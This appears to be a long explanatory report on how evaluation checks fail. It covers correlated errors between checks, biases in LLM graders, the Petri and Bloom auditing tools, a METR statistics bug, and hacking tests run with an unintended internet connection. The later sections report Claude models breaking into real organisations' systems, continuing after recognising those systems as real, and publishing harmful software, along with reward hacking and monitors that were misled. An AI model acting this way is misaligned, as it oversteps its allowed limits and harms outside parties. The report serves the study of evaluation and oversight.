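The first term is the probability that both checks miss an error if they are independent. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often they miss the same error than they would by chance. If both checks miss 10% of errors and r is 0, an error gets past both 1% of the time. If r is 0.5, this rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, so the second check misses 55% of the errors that the first one missed.

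A second check's independence from the first can matter more than its accuracy. If the first check misses 10% of errors and an independent second check misses 30%, together they miss 3%. Two checks that each miss 10%, with a correlation (r) of 0.5 between their misses, together miss 5.5%. A person who reads transcripts and overlooks three errors in ten could therefore be more useful than a second program that overlooks only one in ten but shares much of the first program's code. If both checks use the same grading code, r is 1 for any fault in that code.

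When misses are rare, even a tiny correlation between two checks has a large effect on how often both miss. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a typical pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. If every program had the average failure rate of 0.07% and failed independently, a pair would fail together on only about 0.5 inputs in a million. A correlation (r) of about 0.018 is enough to account for the difference. An evaluator would therefore need very strong evidence that two checks are independent before multiplying their small miss rates.

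Like a and b, the values of m₁, m₂ and r have to come from outside the harness. One way to estimate them is to use cases where the right answer is known.

### Brain-imaging software and data with no effect

*Known-answer testing* means running a tool on input for which the correct output is already known. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) did this in *Cluster failure* with SPM, FSL and AFNI, the three most common software packages for analysing functional MRI scans. Researchers use these scans to find which parts of the brain become active during a task.

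Eklund and colleagues analysed scans of healthy people at rest as if the people had been doing a task, or divided the people into random groups and looked for differences between the groups. There was no true effect to find, so any active region that the software reported was a false positive. They ran 3 million analyses, and at the usual settings 5% should have produced a false positive.

One common method selects every point in the brain where the signal exceeds a threshold, then tests whether groups of neighbouring points are too large to be due to chance. With a lenient threshold, the chance of at least one false positive reached about 70% in the worst cases. The method performed well with a strict threshold, as did tests of individual points.

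*Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) explains that the method wrongly assumed that the similarity between neighbouring points fades quickly with distance and that scans are equally smooth throughout the brain. The similarity actually extends further, so random noise produces larger groups than the method allows for. A researcher who ran the same data through a second package could have got the same false result, because the error came from the standard method's assumptions and not from a bug in one program.

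The experiment became famous partly for a claim that its own researchers withdrew. The paper originally stated that the results questioned the validity of "some 40,000 fMRI studies", and headlines repeated the claim. Nichols asked the journal for a correction. According to Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016), the journal declined at first, and he posted the changes elsewhere. It published *Correction for Eklund et al., Cluster failure* that August. The replacement wording, given in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), refers only to "a number of" studies and to "weakly significant" results.

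Eklund and colleagues later estimated that at least 10% of 23,000 published studies had used the problematic threshold. Those 2,300 or so studies are not necessarily wrong. As Discover points out, a 70% chance of at least one false positive doesn't mean that 70% of positives are false, because a study may also have found many real effects. The test measured how unreliable the software was under certain settings, and someone would still have to re-examine individual studies to find the mistaken conclusions.

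Some specialists thought that even the corrected findings overstated the problem. *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates* (2017), a reply concerning AFNI, calls the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist" because they focused on the highest error rates, when typical rates were much lower. Many researchers had used the method with a lenient threshold, although *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* argues that theorists already knew it fails under that condition.

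Other critics questioned whether the correct answer was known. All the volunteers had the same imaginary task schedule, so if their brains or the scanner behaved similarly at certain moments, the software might have detected something real. Eklund and colleagues repeated the analysis with two imaginary tasks and a different random schedule for each person, and the error rates did not fall. But in one of the three sets of scans, from Oulu in Finland, they found that physical processes such as breathing and heartbeat had probably left a consistent pattern, so some of the apparent false positives there came from the data rather than the statistical method.

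Testing the software on scans with no true effect can reveal false positives, but not how often it misses real brain activity. A harness has the same limitation if its only known-answer test is an agent that does nothing and should score zero. That test would expose some false passes, but finding false fails requires solutions known to be correct.

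## Tests of AI models used as graders

A long transcript can take a person hours to read, so evaluators increasingly use model graders, often called LLM judges. These graders are most useful for behaviour that a fixed rule can't recognise, such as flattery or deception. Researchers can test a model grader much as Eklund and colleagues tested brain-imaging software, by running it on cases with known answers. But for model graders, the known answer is usually a person's opinion, and people often disagree about whether a reply is deceptive.

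### From a hundred conversations to one percentage

Some tools now automate the whole test. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic that starts from a researcher's description of a behaviour. One model turns the description into detailed scenarios, each with a simulated user. Another plays that user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls. A grader scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and a "meta-judge" summarises the results in a report. The researcher can choose a different model for each role or use the same one for all of them.

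Bloom's main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Suppose two models each have a share of 20% after 100 conversations. One might have 20 conversations at 7 and 80 at 6, which suggests a mild but constant problem. The other might have 20 at 10 and 80 at 1, which suggests a severe but occasional one.

Bloom can also report average scores, and it keeps the transcripts. But a busy reader may look only at the percentage, its error bar and the written report. The meta-judge works from the grader's scores and summaries, so if the grader missed a lie in a transcript, it won't appear in the report.

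The result also depends on which model plays the user. Gupta and colleagues gave one model hidden instructions to become increasingly peppy, then had several models play the user in the same scenarios with it and with a normal model. The same grader scored the peppy model about 6 points higher than the normal one when Claude Opus 4.1 played the user, but about 1 point higher when GPT-5 did.

That experiment was part of a known-answer test with ten planted quirks. Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the normal one on nine of them. The exception was self-promotion. The team read the transcripts and found that the normal model promoted itself just as much, so the grader had been right, though nobody could have known that from the scores.

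### Agreement with human labels

To check Bloom's grader against people, the team scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared those scores with the ones 11 models gave as graders. Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. A rank correlation of 1 means that the grader and the person put the transcripts in the same order, but their scores can still differ, for example if the grader adds two points to every score. The team had refined the grader's instructions by studying mistakes made by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which probably improved the two models' results.

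Agreement between people and AI graders can be very high when the question is narrow. In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for analysing brain scans, people confirmed 261 of the AI grader's 272 verdicts, and the other 11 were off by one step on the scale. The people checking seem to have been able to see the grader's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

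A model grader can also have high average agreement with people but do worse on some tasks. *Hippo* (2026) used a model to judge whether web-browsing agents had really solved a task or had passed by luck. The model agreed with human labels on 183 of 194 runs (94.3%), but on only 84.6% of the runs on a map website, which accounted for six of the 11 disagreements. These figures leave out six runs on which the two human reviewers disagreed or couldn't decide, and those were probably among the hardest. Agreement can be much lower when the question is a matter of taste. Business Standard reports that a model judging AI safety research proposals agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases.

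Error rates for safety judgements are easy to misread. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) studied how models respond to harmful requests. Two experts labelled 270 responses, and the AI grader agreed with them on 234. It missed 26 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. The paper reports these as a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, but both percentages are shares of all 270 responses. Its other figures imply that about 195 responses were unsafe and 75 were safe, so the grader missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

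The paper concludes that its attack success rates are lower bounds, because the grader missed more unsafe responses than it wrongly flagged safe ones. That is true of this sample, in which most responses were unsafe. But if only 10% of a model's responses were unsafe, a grader with these error rates would report about 21%.

Error rates can also vary with the material being graded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested graders on responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. These prompts can produce strange, distorted text, and the style of reply varies with the model and the defence. Graders that had done well on ordinary harmful material became unreliable under these conditions, and the study found no consistent connection between a single grader's scores and human ratings. A developer testing a new defence is therefore likely to be using the grader on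 the kind of text where it is least reliable.

### Favouring their own answers

A grader may prefer its own answers because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, accounts for this by comparing the rank a grader gives its own answer with the rank outside graders give the same answer. Every grader ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside graders did. The bias persisted after the study adjusted for the order of the answers and how generous each grader was, and removing the scoring rubric didn't weaken it. Revealing which model had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names would offer little protection.

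Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, got a different result when they removed writing style from the test. Ten models judged sets of story constraints that they or other models had picked from a shared list. Without labels, the preference for their own selections disappeared. With labels, graders gave higher scores to selections marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another model's, whether or not the labels were true. Naming the model may matter less for medical answers because the text already carries many traces of the model that wrote it.

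Some of a grader's apparent favouritism toward its own answers may be ordinary error. A grader that can't solve a hard problem may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong, and it might be just as likely to pick another model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often each happens. For example, if a grader picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time and a similarly capable model's wrong answer 35% of the time on the same questions, only the extra 5 percentage points are self-preference. The full 40% still matters to an evaluator who wants an accurate score, because all of those picks are errors.

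### Models that make the same mistakes

Using another company's model as the grader is an obvious remedy for self-preference, but it helps less if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

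Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Faulty answer keys may also explain part of the trend. If the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, they appear to share a mistake, and this will happen most often with accurate models.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, and found that the grader gave too much credit to models weaker than itself and too little to stronger ones. Suppose a grader would get 80 of 100 questions right. A weaker model gets 60 right, and its errors include all 20 questions the grader gets wrong. If the two give the same wrong answer on 12 of those 20, the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60. A stronger model gets 90 right, and its ten errors are all among the grader's 20. If it shares six wrong answers with the grader, it scores 86 instead of 90, because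 the grader rejects ten correct answers and accepts six wrong ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether graders favour models that resemble them. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree on all the answers they both get right. Two models that are each 90% accurate and make unrelated mistakes will still be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The standard correction is

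similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than would be expected from their accuracy, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

Nine graders then marked written answers from 39 models, using only their own knowledge. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen grader marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67%. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

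In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, using several graders together is now a weaker safeguard. But the models in both studies are old by 2026 standards. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that they found a correlation and did not show that similarity causes the higher marks.

Models can share preferences about form as well. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which graders favoured long answers or options in certain positions. An evaluator can cancel out position effects by asking twice with the answers swapped, but length is harder to correct for because a longer answer is sometimes better. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper that a grader may rate a reply containing harmful information as safe because it includes a warning.

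### How Petri scores a conversation

Petri is a tool for finding worrying behaviour in AI models. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has now handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the tool is independent of any AI company.

According to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a person first writes a short instruction, such as one to test whether an AI financial adviser will resist an update that favours risky investments. An "auditor" model plays the user, invents files and tools, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A grader model then quotes the important moments, writes a summary and scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on each of 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user or trying to preserve itself. Anthropic found that the grader invented details far less often when it had to collect quotations first.

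The score on one item can depend on which other items are on the scoring form. Graders sometimes marked a conversation as "misaligned" when the instructions explicitly told them not to, apparently because of something else in it. Adding dimensions such as "disappointing behavior", where graders could record it instead, seemed to help, although Anthropic describes the evidence as anecdotal.

Neither the launch post nor Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives a figure for how often the grader agrees with people. Anthropic tells users to check the grader against a small set of transcripts they reviewed themselves. It also advises them to compare models' scores rather than treat a score as the true rate of a behaviour, because the score depends heavily on which scenarios the user includes.

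For the launch, Anthropic had five models take turns as auditor and grader. One of them, o4-mini, consistently gave lower misalignment scores than the others, and Anthropic recommends against using it alone. GPT-5 broadly agreed with the other graders about most models but was more lenient towards three OpenAI models, including itself. Anthropic reduced the effect of these differences by averaging over all 25 combinations of auditor and grader.

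In the 2026 update, the graders came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the two models with the best results were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Those models may well have behaved best, so the result isn't in itself evidence of bias, but it would be more convincing if graders from other companies had agreed.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used graders from companies whose models they weren't testing. They had started with Claude Sonnet 5, but it often refused to grade the conversations. Agreement among the three graders was moderate, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

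The auditor's starting information made a bigger difference. In one test, Grok 4.5 played both the auditor and the tested model, and the graders looked for *reward hacking*, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. The average score was 4.8 when the auditor had no extra material, 1.3 when it could consult a real codebase, and 9.1 when it could read about a related benchmark and see the tested model's earlier attempts at it. A reader who saw only one of these averages could conclude that Grok 4.5 hardly ever cheats or that it nearly always does. Each average came from 20 conversations, but random variation can't plausibly explain such large gaps.

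Slater and colleagues also ran another team's reward-hacking scenarios and scored the same conversations twice, once on the 1-to-10 scale and once with the other team's yes-or-no question. On the 1-to-10 scale, access to codebases clearly lowered the scores in three of four pairings of auditor and tested model. With the yes-or-no question, the effect was not statistically significant, probably because the question was too coarse to capture it.

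*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports a more favorable result for Petri, from a comparison of ordinary models with copies whose safety training had been removed. On Petri's "concerning" dimension, an altered model would score worse than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, and changing the auditor or grader had little effect. But this figure covers only the combinations of auditor and grader that the study considered reliable, and the difference between the models was about as large as such differences get. Comparing two versions of a well-behaved model is much harder for a developer.

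### A rare behaviour in 10,000 conversations

Developers often want to know about rare behaviour. Suppose a model deceives the user in 1% of 10,000 conversations, and a grader catches 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No deception | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 2.9% of conversations as deceptive, nearly three times the true rate, and only 31% of those it flags contain deception. Yet it classifies 97.9% of all conversations correctly. A grader that never flagged anything would classify about 99% correctly, so a high agreement rate is little evidence that a grader can detect something rare.

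Comparing two models is safer if the grader makes errors at the same rate for both. A model that deceives in 3% of conversations would have a reported rate of 4.6%, correctly higher than the other model's 2.9%. But if the grader is lenient towards the worse model and wrongly flags only 0.2% of its honest conversations, that model's reported rate falls to 2.9% and the two look the same.

Adding a second grader can remove many of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates and makes unrelated mistakes, both graders will flag only 81 real cases and about four false alarms. If the correlation between their false alarms is 0.5, the shared-error formula gives about 101 false alarms. The overlap that Kim and Goel found between models' mistakes therefore matters a lot, although neither study measured it for this kind of grading.

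### The case for automation

The strongest argument for using models as graders is that they can read much more than people can. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to review what contractors had typed while some safeguards were disabled. The contractors had generated about 133 million exchanges. At one exchange a minute, a person would need more than 1,000 working years to read them all.

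Even the imperfect grader in the example makes deception much easier to find. Someone reading the 288 conversations it flagged would find 90 real cases, compared with about three in 288 conversations chosen at random. Models can also find errors that people have missed, as they did in CAISI's search for cheating and Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath, although people then checked the results in both cases.

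Consistency is a weaker argument, partly because it varies between models. When Gupta and colleagues had models grade the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its scores, but GPT-5 often did. A consistent grader makes it easier to compare results over time, but it will also repeat the same mistake in every conversation.

These results support using model graders to decide what people should read. They give much less support to publishing a grader's flag rate as the rate of a behaviour, at least without a correction.

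### Correcting a rate with human labels

If people label some of the conversations, an evaluator can estimate the grader's error rates and correct for them. In the example, a is 0.10 (the share of real cases missed) and b is 0.02 (the share of other conversations wrongly flagged), so the corrected rate is

(0.0288 − b) / (1 − a − b) = 0.0088 / 0.88 = 1%

This works only if the estimate of b is very precise. Suppose people identify 500 conversations that contain no deception, and the grader flagged ten of them. The best estimate of b is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0% to 3.6%. With b at 1.0%, the corrected rate is 2.1%, and with b at 3.6% it is below zero. Narrowing the interval to 0.3 percentage points either side would take more than 8,000 labelled conversations, and an evaluator with that many labels would have little need for a grader. For a behaviour that occurs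 in 30% of conversations, the same 500 labels would be enough, because the corrected rate would stay between about 29% and 31%.

For rare behaviour, it is better to sample the flagged and unflagged conversations separately. The true rate is

p = f × v + (1 − f) × u

where f is the share of conversations flagged, v is the share of flagged conversations that are real cases, and u is the share of unflagged conversations that are real cases. Suppose people read all 288 flagged conversations and find the 90 real cases, then read 300 random unflagged ones and find none. At 95% confidence, u could still be as high as 1%, which would mean up to 97 missed cases. The true rate is therefore between about 0.9% and 1.9%. Reading the same number of conversations at random would typically turn up six cases and give a wider range, from about 0.4% to 2.2%.

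*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a check of three graders on ten conversations each, chosen to include clear and borderline cases. The human readers couldn't see the grader's verdict, which is good practice. But according to the paper, the check can only detect large errors and can't put a tight limit on the overall error rate. Calculating such a limit depends on a random sample from the conversations in question, and even if a grader agreed with people on ten out of ten random conversations, its true agreement rate could be as low as about 70%.

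A grader that matches human labels on one model's conversations may not do so on another's, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* found for jailbreaks. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend checking each combination of grader and tested model against known answers. Human labels can also be wrong or inconsistent, and UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* suggests using several people for subjective questions, such as whether an output is harmful.

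Human labels can't correct for a test that never took place. In one of Slater and colleagues' sycophancy tests, the auditor wrote its commands as ordinary text, so they never ran and the conversation with the tested model never started. The graders gave the empty record the lowest possible sycophancy score, and a person labelling it would have done the same.

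## Case reports of errors that went unnoticed

In 2026, METR and Anthropic each published an account of an error in their own testing that had gone unnoticed for weeks or months. METR had made a statistical mistake in calculating time horizons. Anthropic had run hacking tests in environments that it thought had no internet connection, and in a few of them the models broke into real organisations' systems. In both cases the software ran normally and gave believable results.

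### METR's penalty on the slope

METR estimates a model's time horizon by having it attempt about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and fitting a curve that relates its success rate to how long each task takes a skilled person. The formula, as METR explains, is

success rate = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of 50%. A larger slope, β, makes the success rate fall faster as tasks get longer.

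The software was supposed to choose the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. Until 3 March 2026, it instead looked for the values that maximised

C × (log-likelihood) − β²

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. Subtracting β² penalises steep curves, so the software produced a flatter curve that fit slightly worse. Adding such a penalty is called *regularisation*, and statisticians often do it on purpose to stop a model from fitting noise. But METR says that pulling the slope towards zero was not well motivated here. It fixed the mistake by raising C from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

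A flatter curve raises a strong model's time horizon and lowers a weak model's. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's time horizon, so its many successes hold the curve in place at short task lengths, and a curve that falls more gradually from there reaches 50% at a longer length. A weak model's many failures hold its curve in place at long task lengths, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter length.

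As a simplified example, suppose the results fix a strong model's success rate at 70% on four-hour tasks and a weak model's at 30% on four-minute tasks. The length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Reducing β from 1 to 0.8 then has these effects:

| | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 9.3 hours → 11.5 hours | 2.3 hours → 2.0 hours |
| Weak model | 1.7 minutes → 1.4 minutes | 26 seconds → 15 seconds |

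METR found the same pattern. The penalty had raised the 50% time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, with less effect on models in between. It had also generally lowered 80% time horizons, especially those of earlier models. The correction cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%.

### Why public code and data were not enough

In its explanation of the mistake, METR doesn't say who noticed it or when it entered the code. The wording suggests the penalty had been in the code since METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, almost a year before the correction. It affected at least the January 2026 estimates, which had been public for nearly five weeks by the time of the correction.

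Outsiders could have found the error. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, links to public code, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides the raw data. But that page describes the method as fitting a logistic curve and doesn't mention a penalty. Penalties are common in statistics, so someone who saw the setting in the code could easily have assumed it was deliberate.

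Some people did analyse the data. METR cites Gus Hamilton, who fitted a different kind of curve to it. But anyone who uses a different curve expects somewhat different time horizons, so a difference gives them no particular reason to suspect a mistake in the original.

METR's error bars couldn't have revealed the problem either, because METR calculates them by fitting the same curve, with the same penalty, to random samples of its results.

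A known-answer test would probably have worked better. METR could have invented a model with a ten-hour time horizon, simulated its results on the 230 tasks many times, and checked whether the software returned about ten hours on average. The test would have caught the mistake even if nobody had questioned the penalty.

The mistake was also harder to see in 2025 because the leading models were further from the longest tasks in the collection, where the penalty has its largest effect on strong models. Like the grading errors in CORE-Bench, it mattered more as models improved.

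### A small mistake beside a large uncertainty

The correction lowered METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by about 17%. Aigazine reported the original estimate as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. The corrected estimate is just under 12 hours, which is well inside that interval, and Opus 4.6 still had the longest time horizon that METR had measured by 20 March.

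The effect on the overall trend was also modest. The mistake raised strong models' estimates and lowered weak models', so progress looked slightly faster than it was. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons grew about sixfold in nine months. At that pace, a 20% cut equals about five weeks of progress. In the same note, METR warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

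Several reasonable changes to the analysis would lower the estimate for Opus 4.6 by more than the correction did. The percentages below are relative to the corrected estimate of 12 hours, except the percentage for the correction itself.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Removing the penalty (the correction) | −17% |
| Treating all tasks over 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | −10% to −15% for recent models |
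| Giving every model's curve the same slope | about −30% |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | −40% |
| Adjusting for errors in the task lengths | −25% to −40%, very uncertain |

METR tested different curves on groups of tasks that it had left out of the fitting, and the version with the same slope for every AI model made the best predictions. Using a shared slope is therefore a legitimate choice, but such a choice can matter more than an outright mistake in the statistical model.

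METR also found that Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when METR counted every task under 15 minutes as passed. The model occasionally fails tasks that should be very easy, and such failures would be almost impossible under a steep curve. The software therefore fits a flatter curve, which lengthens the time horizon, as the penalty did. The correction removed one cause of the overly flat curve, but this larger one remains.

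The task lengths are uncertain too. METR had measured how long people take for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. But in an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said that almost all the uncertainty concerns how models' abilities carry over to the real world, and that statistical noise is a tiny part of the total.

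The mistake was therefore minor for most uses of time horizons, although it always raised the strongest models' estimates.

### Hacking tests with an open connection

Irregular, a security company based in Tel Aviv, builds simulated computer networks to test AI models' hacking skills. In a typical exercise, a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic used these exercises to assess new versions of Claude before release, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off to measure the model's full ability. Anthropic told Claude that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but in some exercises the machines were connected to the internet.

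Anthropic discovered three incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations only because of a different problem at another company. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all hacking tests and began searching its own transcripts for signs of internet access. It had found the three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

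In six of the 141,006 runs searched, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Four of the six involved the same organisation, whose name happened to match the fictional target's, and the models reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations before publishing its report, and neither had noticed anything.

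Anthropic later reported that its search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of transcripts from environments that also had internet access. The company came across them in August while gathering material for METR's planned review. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The earliest of the other three was in April, so the new one brought the total to seven runs and extended the known duration of the problem from about three months to about six.

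Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

That result is reassuring, though less so than the size of the search suggests. The search found all four known incidents, which served as a test of the method. But a method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also have been easier to find than any that remain.

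### Evidence in the transcripts

Anthropic already had transcripts showing what had happened. In all four runs against the company with the matching name, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued anyway. Anyone who read that part of any of the four transcripts would have had good reason to stop the tests.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after a test. It monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but its security work had largely overlooked tests run by outside companies.

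Random sampling was unlikely to find something this rare. Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including one of the six runs, and would have needed to read about 15,000 for an even chance. The seven runs eventually identified were also long, each containing roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that hacking tests are unusually hard to monitor. Security tools normally raise an alarm when they detect an attack, but nearly everything the model does in these tests is an attack. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests.

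These are good explanations for missing the rare attacks, but they don't explain why nobody noticed the connection, which was presumably open in every run of an affected exercise. Someone could have checked for it before testing began by trying to load a public web page from inside each environment. That takes a few seconds and doesn't require finding seven unusual runs among a huge number of ordinary ones.

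Anthropic and Irregular split responsibility for the setup. Anthropic wrote that there was no internet access, Irregular supplied the machines, and nobody checked that statement against the machines. Anthropic attributes the problem to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The harness that Gilda and Gilda described failed in a similar way, when a default value in one program hid a verdict produced by another.

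### What each party would now check

Anthropic says that either company could have tested every possible route to the internet beforehand, monitored the runs as they happened, and reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic also regrets stating in its instructions that there was no internet access without limiting where Claude could look. It now wants instructions to include "You should not access the internet", which would still apply if Claude turned out to have access.

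Irregular plans to agree more clearly with its customers on the setup of each exercise, and to check before each run that fictional company names don't match real websites. It had checked the name in this case, but missed the real website, which was obscure. Even a thorough check can go out of date, because people register new web addresses all the time.

Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was less sympathetic. He told Semafor that keeping models off the internet is a matter of "basic control measures" (*Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers*, 2026).

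The two companies' accounts don't fully match. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. This may be because Irregular's post focuses on the exercise with the matching company name. The difference matters because a fault in one scenario calls for a narrower check than a fault in how a company sets up its scenarios.

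It's also unclear whether anyone saw a warning sign. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether staff at either company had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether anybody had kept network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. In a letter of 2 September, he complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed these questions. The remedy would depend on whether nobody had kept logs or nobody had been assigned to read them.

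### Other developers with the same tester

Another customer, Meta, was affected as well as Anthropic. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026), Meta said that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had unintended internet access during a test because of a configuration error by the same company. The model then breached an outside company's systems.

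An OpenAI model also reached an outside organisation during a test at Irregular. CyberScoop names GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests. The incident was separate from the Hugging Face breach, although eSecurity Planet treats that breach as one of Irregular's cases. ComplexDiscovery treats the two as separate and links Irregular only to the smaller OpenAI incident.

A model escaping a sealed environment and an environment that was never sealed call for different checks. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of an environment that was meant to be sealed. Irregular's environments were open, so the models had nothing to break out of. Trying to connect to the internet from inside would have exposed Irregular's fault but not the flaw in OpenAI's environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* needed a correction to make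 clear that Claude had not "escaped".

Irregular's cases resemble the invented example of ten developers sharing one harness. Anthropic describes outside testers as a source of independent assessments, and Irregular was independent of Anthropic in that a separate company had built the tests. But if a developer had compared its experience with another customer's, both results would have come from the same supplier. Sharing a supplier did help once Anthropic had found the fault, because Irregular could disable the affected test for everyone and its other customers knew where to look.

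None of this shows whether the open connection changed the models' test scores. Seven runs are too few to change the scores much, but other runs could have used the internet harmlessly, for example to look up a technique, and scored higher as a result. Anthropic's July report counts only the runs that reached other organisations' systems, so it can't show whether this happened.

### Anthropic's change of mind about the models

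The fault more clearly affected what Anthropic concluded about Claude's behaviour. In July, the company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told that everything was simulated, and they often wrote in their reasoning that they believed it.

Anthropic later tested that explanation on its most worrying case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had published harmful software on a public website. It restarted the model from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown single pieces of evidence without the preceding conversation were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

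Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on with the task, and the models were also reckless. It says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. Anthropic also had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its pre-release tests. The false statement in the instructions still matters because it gave the models a convenient reason to doubt what they saw.

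The same reasoning can mislead software that reads transcripts. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents, those that review a model's reasoning after a run caught all but the Mythos 5 case, where the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably detected these behaviours.

### Faults that nobody has reported

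| Fault | Time undetected | What led to its discovery | Conclusion affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's penalty on the slope | Between five weeks and a year | Not stated in METR's explanation | The time horizons of the strongest models, which were too long |
| Internet access in Irregular's tests | About six months | OpenAI's disclosure of an unrelated breach | Anthropic's belief that its tests were sealed off |
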